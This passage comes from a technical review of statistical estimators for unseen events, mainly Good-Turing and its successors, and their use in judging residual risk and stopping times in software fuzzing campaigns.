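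A better approximation of the population might help. In *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) estimate all the class probabilities together. They treat the probabilities as draws from a common distribution and choose the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. They prove that this method comes closer to the best achievable result than a widely used version of Good-Turing, and it also did better in their tests on English texts and US census data. Good-Turing did better on small samples from very uneven artificial populations. The new method requires the number of possible classes. Where that number is known, the method could replace Good-Turing in Lee and Böhme's search and remove the circularity.

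In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) propose a much simpler correction for small samples. It moves the Good-Turing estimate slightly towards one half, and further when singletons make up more of the observed probability. In their example, an AI language model answered the same question 15 times, and three of its six different answers occurred only once. The correction raised the estimate from 0.200 to 0.204, and the true value was 0.210. In 144 experiments on artificial populations, it was about as accurate and stable as Good-Turing at estimating the missing mass. It raises any estimate below one half, even if the estimate was not too low. Neither Vipulanandan and colleagues nor Han and colleagues compared their method with the evolved estimator.

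Lee and Böhme suggest extending their analysis to a related question: how many new classes will a further sample contain? The classical answer is the Good-Toulmin estimator, another alternating sum of frequency counts. If the further sample is r times as long as the first, the estimate is

r·Φ1 − r²·Φ2 + r³·Φ3 − …

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, proves that for r up to 1, the estimator's worst-case MSE is at most 1 + r times the lowest that any estimator can achieve. When the further sample is a tenth as long as the first (r = 0.1), another estimator could therefore reduce the worst-case MSE by at most about 9 per cent.

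There is more to gain when r is above 1. The weights then grow rapidly, so small changes in the counts cause large changes in the prediction, as Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025) explain in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*. Eriksson also finds better weights by optimisation, but chooses them before seeing any data, to do well in the worst case. Eriksson can therefore prove how close the result is to the best possible among weighted sums of the counts. Eriksson's estimator also beat a standard method on several real data sets with many rare species. Whatever the weights, reliable prediction for every population is possible only up to a further sample about log n times as long as the first, up to a constant factor, as Hao and Li show in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*.

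## What the estimates guarantee in software testing

The estimators so far assume that each draw belongs to exactly one class. A program run usually breaks this assumption, because a single input can pass through hundreds or thousands of code elements, which here are basic blocks (stretches of code without branches). A run that finds something new may therefore find several new classes at once.

### Three quantities

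The residual risk is the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. It is at most the discovery probability, the chance that the next input reveals any new element, because a new bug counts as a new element. The discovery probability is at most the coverage rate, the expected number of new elements the next input reveals, because an input that reveals anything new reveals at least one new element.

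Suppose one input in 100 enters a part of the program that no earlier input has reached. Each of these inputs passes through 500 new elements, and one in ten of these inputs crashes the program. The residual risk is then 0.001, the discovery probability is 0.01, and the coverage rate is about 5 new elements per input.

When each run covers many elements, the Good-Turing formula estimates the coverage rate. Böhme used it as a conservative estimate of the other two quantities, but an estimate above 1 is useless as an upper bound on a probability.

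The exact formula that Lee and Böhme give for the expected missing mass also applies to the expected coverage rate. Expected values add up whether or not the elements are independent, so the formula depends only on each element's own probability p of appearing in a run. The expected number of new elements is still Σ p (1 − p)^n, and the series is the same. But the minimal-bias estimator fails badly here because every run reaches some elements, such as the first block of the program. Each of these has p = 1 and shifts the estimate up by 1 if the number of runs n is odd and down by 1 if it is even. Stopping the series after two terms avoids this.

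There is no such formula for the discovery probability. If two unseen elements each appear in one run in 100, the coverage rate is 0.02 whether or not they appear together. The discovery probability is 0.01 if they always appear together and 0.02 if they never do. The expected frequency counts are the same in both cases.

### Counting runs instead of elements

In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) estimate the discovery probability directly, as the fraction of runs that contain at least one singleton. The estimator comes from a 1993 paper by Ma and Chao on Chinese poems, in which several rare characters can share a line.

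The argument for Good-Turing also applies to whole runs. A run set aside at random is new relative to the others only if it contains a singleton. The share of runs with a singleton is therefore an unbiased estimate of the discovery probability after n − 1 runs, and on average it slightly overestimates the probability after n runs. If every run belongs to only one class, this share equals the Good-Turing estimate.

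Lee and Böhme illustrate the difference with an imaginary program. Most inputs take a path of 20 to 30 elements, but a few enter a branch where the paths have about 1,000. After 99 runs, two runs contain a total of four singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0.04 and the new estimate is 0.02. Run 100 is the first to enter the long branch, and it raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the Good-Turing estimate to 10.21. The new estimate rises only to 0.03, because one more run contains a singleton. The Good-Turing estimate is still 5.39 after 189 runs. Run 190 then enters the long branch again by a partly different route, which adds about 500 singletons and raises the Good-Turing estimate to 8.07.

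Lee and Böhme attribute such jumps partly to Good-Turing's assumption that the elements are independent. The estimator doesn't need this assumption when it estimates the coverage rate, because its average is the same whether or not the elements are independent. But its estimates vary more when the elements are dependent, because a single run can add or remove hundreds of singletons.

The new method ignores about 43 per cent of the blocks, because monitoring the others is enough to identify the runs with singletons. It also stores only the current groups of singletons instead of a full record of every run. These two savings make it practical for long campaigns.

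### Tests on real programs

Lee and Böhme compared the two estimates on eight programs from FuzzBench, a benchmark for fuzzers. They did not include the evolved estimator. They used the fuzzer AFL++ and switched off the feature that lets it build on inputs that reached new code, so the inputs came from a fixed distribution. They ran 20 campaigns per program and judged the estimates over the first 24 hours. They compared each estimate after n runs with the share of the next n runs that reached an element not reached in the first n.

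For the median program, the new estimate's error was about one-fifth of Good-Turing's. The ratio ranged from 2 per cent for the database Sqlite3 to 95 per cent for the image library Libpng. One campaign on the font library Freetype2 had 425 singletons after 24 hours, but only 59 runs contained any. Of the next n runs, 58 reached new code, so Good-Turing was about seven times too high and the new estimate was almost exactly right. A Libpng campaign had six singletons in six different runs, so the two estimates were equal. Both were twice the reference value, but that value was very uncertain because it was based on only three runs.

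A tester can choose a threshold for either estimate and stop testing when the estimate falls to it. The table shows some of the average stopping times in minutes.

| Program | Threshold | Reference | New estimate | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 10⁻³ | 6.4 | 7.2 | 355.9 |
| Libxml2 | 10⁻³ | 59.2 | 57.3 | 111.0 |
| Freetype2 | 10⁻⁴ | 92.6 | 92.2 | 354.6 |
| Libjpeg | 10⁻⁶ | 469.4 | 571.7 | 1,064.5 |
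| Zlib | 10⁻⁷ | 240.5 | 551.2 | 692.9 |
| Libpng | 10⁻⁷ | 291.7 | 539.3 | 565.1 |
| Libpcap | 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 | 567.2 | 780.7 |

Excluding Libpcap, the median error of the new stopping times was about one-seventh of Good-Turing's. The gain was much smaller at a threshold of 10⁻⁷, where the new error was between 69 and 91 per cent of Good-Turing's. The smaller gain matters because a tester worried about security will want a low threshold.

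Both estimates seem to fail completely for Libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. Lee and Böhme attribute this to how little new code the fuzzer found, but the reference time of 1.6 minutes is almost certainly wrong. The fuzzer had made only about half a million runs by then, far too few to measure a probability of 10⁻⁸. Lee and Böhme replace any reference value of zero with the smallest non-zero value from the whole campaign, and this replacement probably met the threshold. They also never let the number of singletons fall below one, so neither estimate could reach 10⁻⁸ before 100 million runs, which took about five hours.

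The stopping errors also do not show how much individual campaigns vary. In every row of the published results, the error equals the difference between the average stopping times, so campaigns that stopped too early cancel out those that stopped too late. The published error for Freetype2 is 0.34 minutes, but a single campaign could be off by much more.

### How close the estimates come to the risk of a bug

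In a separate test, Lee and Böhme ran five campaigns on each of four programs with bugs the fuzzer could find within a day. The table shows the average error as a multiple of the residual risk.

| Program | Good-Turing | New estimate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimp | 1,091 | 53 | 20-fold |
| File | 124 | 38 | 3-fold |
| Harfbuzz | 3,557 | 348 | 10-fold |
| Libxml2 | 1,190 | 108 | 11-fold |

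They describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, which is generous for Assimp, Harfbuzz and Libxml2 and wrong for File. Even the new estimate is roughly 40 to 350 times the risk, because most new code does not contain a bug that the input triggers. The reference risk counts only the bugs that the fuzzer eventually found, so it is probably too low, and this exaggerates both errors. (The printed formula for a bug's probability divides the number of the run that first revealed the bug by the total number of runs. This must be a mistake, since it would make the bugs that are hardest to find the most probable.)

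### What a low estimate guarantees

The estimate of the discovery probability comes with no confidence level. An estimate of 10⁻⁶, for example, does not mean that a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the discovery probability is below 10⁻⁶.

Good-Turing's large overestimate was an unintended safety margin, and the new estimate removes most of it. An estimate that is almost right on average will often be too low. For Libxml2 at a threshold of 10⁻³, the new rule stopped testing after 57.3 minutes on average, about two minutes before the reference value reached the threshold. Stopping the first time a fluctuating estimate touches the threshold can make this worse, because the estimate is more likely to be too low at that moment.

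If the fuzzer draws its inputs from a fixed distribution, the tester can get a much simpler guarantee for the residual risk. Suppose n runs have revealed no bug. If the probability of a bug were above 3/n per run, the chance of seeing none in n runs would be below (1 − 3/n)^n, which is about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the residual risk is below 3/n. In the Freetype2 campaign where 59 runs contained singletons, the new estimate was 59/n, about 20 times this limit.

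Lee and Böhme call the discovery probability the best possible upper bound on the residual risk when nobody knows which classes are bugs. But a long run without bugs is also evidence about the risk, and the simple rule uses that evidence. When the distribution is fixed, the discovery probability is therefore more useful for judging whether further fuzzing will reach new code than for bounding the risk of a bug.

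### Fuzzers that change their own inputs

The 3/n rule fails for greybox fuzzing, the most common kind, in which the fuzzer builds new inputs from saved ones, as AFL does. Suppose one input in a million gets past a certain check. Once the fuzzer has saved such an input, it may base one new input in ten on it, and the code behind the check becomes far easier to reach. The fuzzer is then more likely to trigger any bug in that code, and the earlier runs are poor evidence about such a bug because hardly any of them got past the check.

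Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who relies on them might have to continue for orders of magnitude longer to actually reach the estimated level of risk. Böhme and colleagues argue that the residual risk cannot be estimated directly in greybox fuzzing, but that the discovery probability is an excellent upper bound on it.

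They proposed two kinds of estimator. The "reset" estimator counts only singletons from the most recent part of the campaign, for example since the fuzzer last saved an input. The "mean local" estimator keeps a separate record for each saved input and estimates the discovery probability for new inputs made from it. It then averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each saved input. Lee and Böhme made a dependency-aware version of the mean local estimator by counting groups of singletons that appeared in the same run instead of individual singletons.

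They tested all three estimators on the same eight programs with greybox fuzzing. On average, the reset estimator was too low by 3.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 2,600), the original mean local estimator was too high by 1.85, and the new version was too high by 1.5 (a factor of about 33). The new version's estimate was about twice the reference value for Sqlite3 but nearly 700 times too high for Jsoncpp, and it was no improvement on the original for Zlib. One common cause of the overestimates is that newly saved inputs get a high default estimate until the fuzzer first picks them.

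Part of the reset estimator's error may come from its formula, which, as Lee and Böhme print it, divides the number of recent singletons by the number of runs in the whole campaign. That would make the estimate far too low in a long campaign. Relative error makes the reset estimator look better than the other two, because an estimate near zero has a relative error of only about 1. But for a tester, the reset estimator is the most dangerous of the three, because it makes a campaign look finished too early.

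### Bugs that another method would find

A bug that requires an input the fuzzer can never produce adds nothing to the residual risk, however easily an attacker could trigger it.

A comparison by Google's security team Project Zero suggests how much this can matter. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep uses a language model to review new code and write test cases that demonstrate bugs. From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep found 45, with an overlap of 25 per cent in the bugs they reported. This method tends to understate the overlap, which Groß put at roughly 60 per cent in dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023.

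By either figure, each tool could find a substantial share of vulnerabilities that the other could not. Groß does not estimate residual risk, but the results imply that a low estimate for one tool would be weak evidence about the bugs the other could find. It would still be a reason to stop running that tool and try another.

### One chosen state, and leaked secrets

A tester may want to know the probability of reaching one particular program state, such as a line that would cause a crash, rather than any new state. Lee and Böhme (2023), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis*, estimate it from the program's structure. They start from the reached statements closest to the target and multiply the share of runs that reached each one by an estimate of the chance of moving on towards the target. At each further branch on the way, they treat all directions as equally likely. On ten programs, with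 a tenth of the runs expected to be needed to reach the target, the estimate was off by 0.91 orders of magnitude on average. Good-Turing was off by 2.41, which is unsurprising because it estimates the total probability of all unseen states. Laplace's rule, in the version they used, was off by 1.28. That figure follows almost entirely from the test's design, because after n runs the rule gives an unreached state a probability of about 2/n, which at that number of runs is 20 times the true probability, or 1.3 orders of magnitude too high. The test also used average counts from many campaigns, so it does not show how much estimates from single campaigns would vary.

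Unseen events also matter when measuring how much a program's visible behaviour reveals about a secret. The standard measure, mutual information, depends on the probability of every combination of secret and output, and a small sample misses many of them. Lee, Minocha and Böhme (2025), in *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis*, use a method from ecology to estimate the probabilities of the missing combinations. They tested it on 22 program variants with four sample sizes each, giving 88 settings. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a leaky program look safe. The best of the method's eight versions underestimated the leak on average in 8 per cent of the settings, compared with 57 per cent for a standard correction called the Miller estimator and 58 per cent for a tool called HyLeak. It was about as accurate as the Miller estimator,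 except in the largest samples, where the Miller estimator was more accurate. In a test on location data, the Miller estimator gave a negative amount of leaked information, which is impossible.
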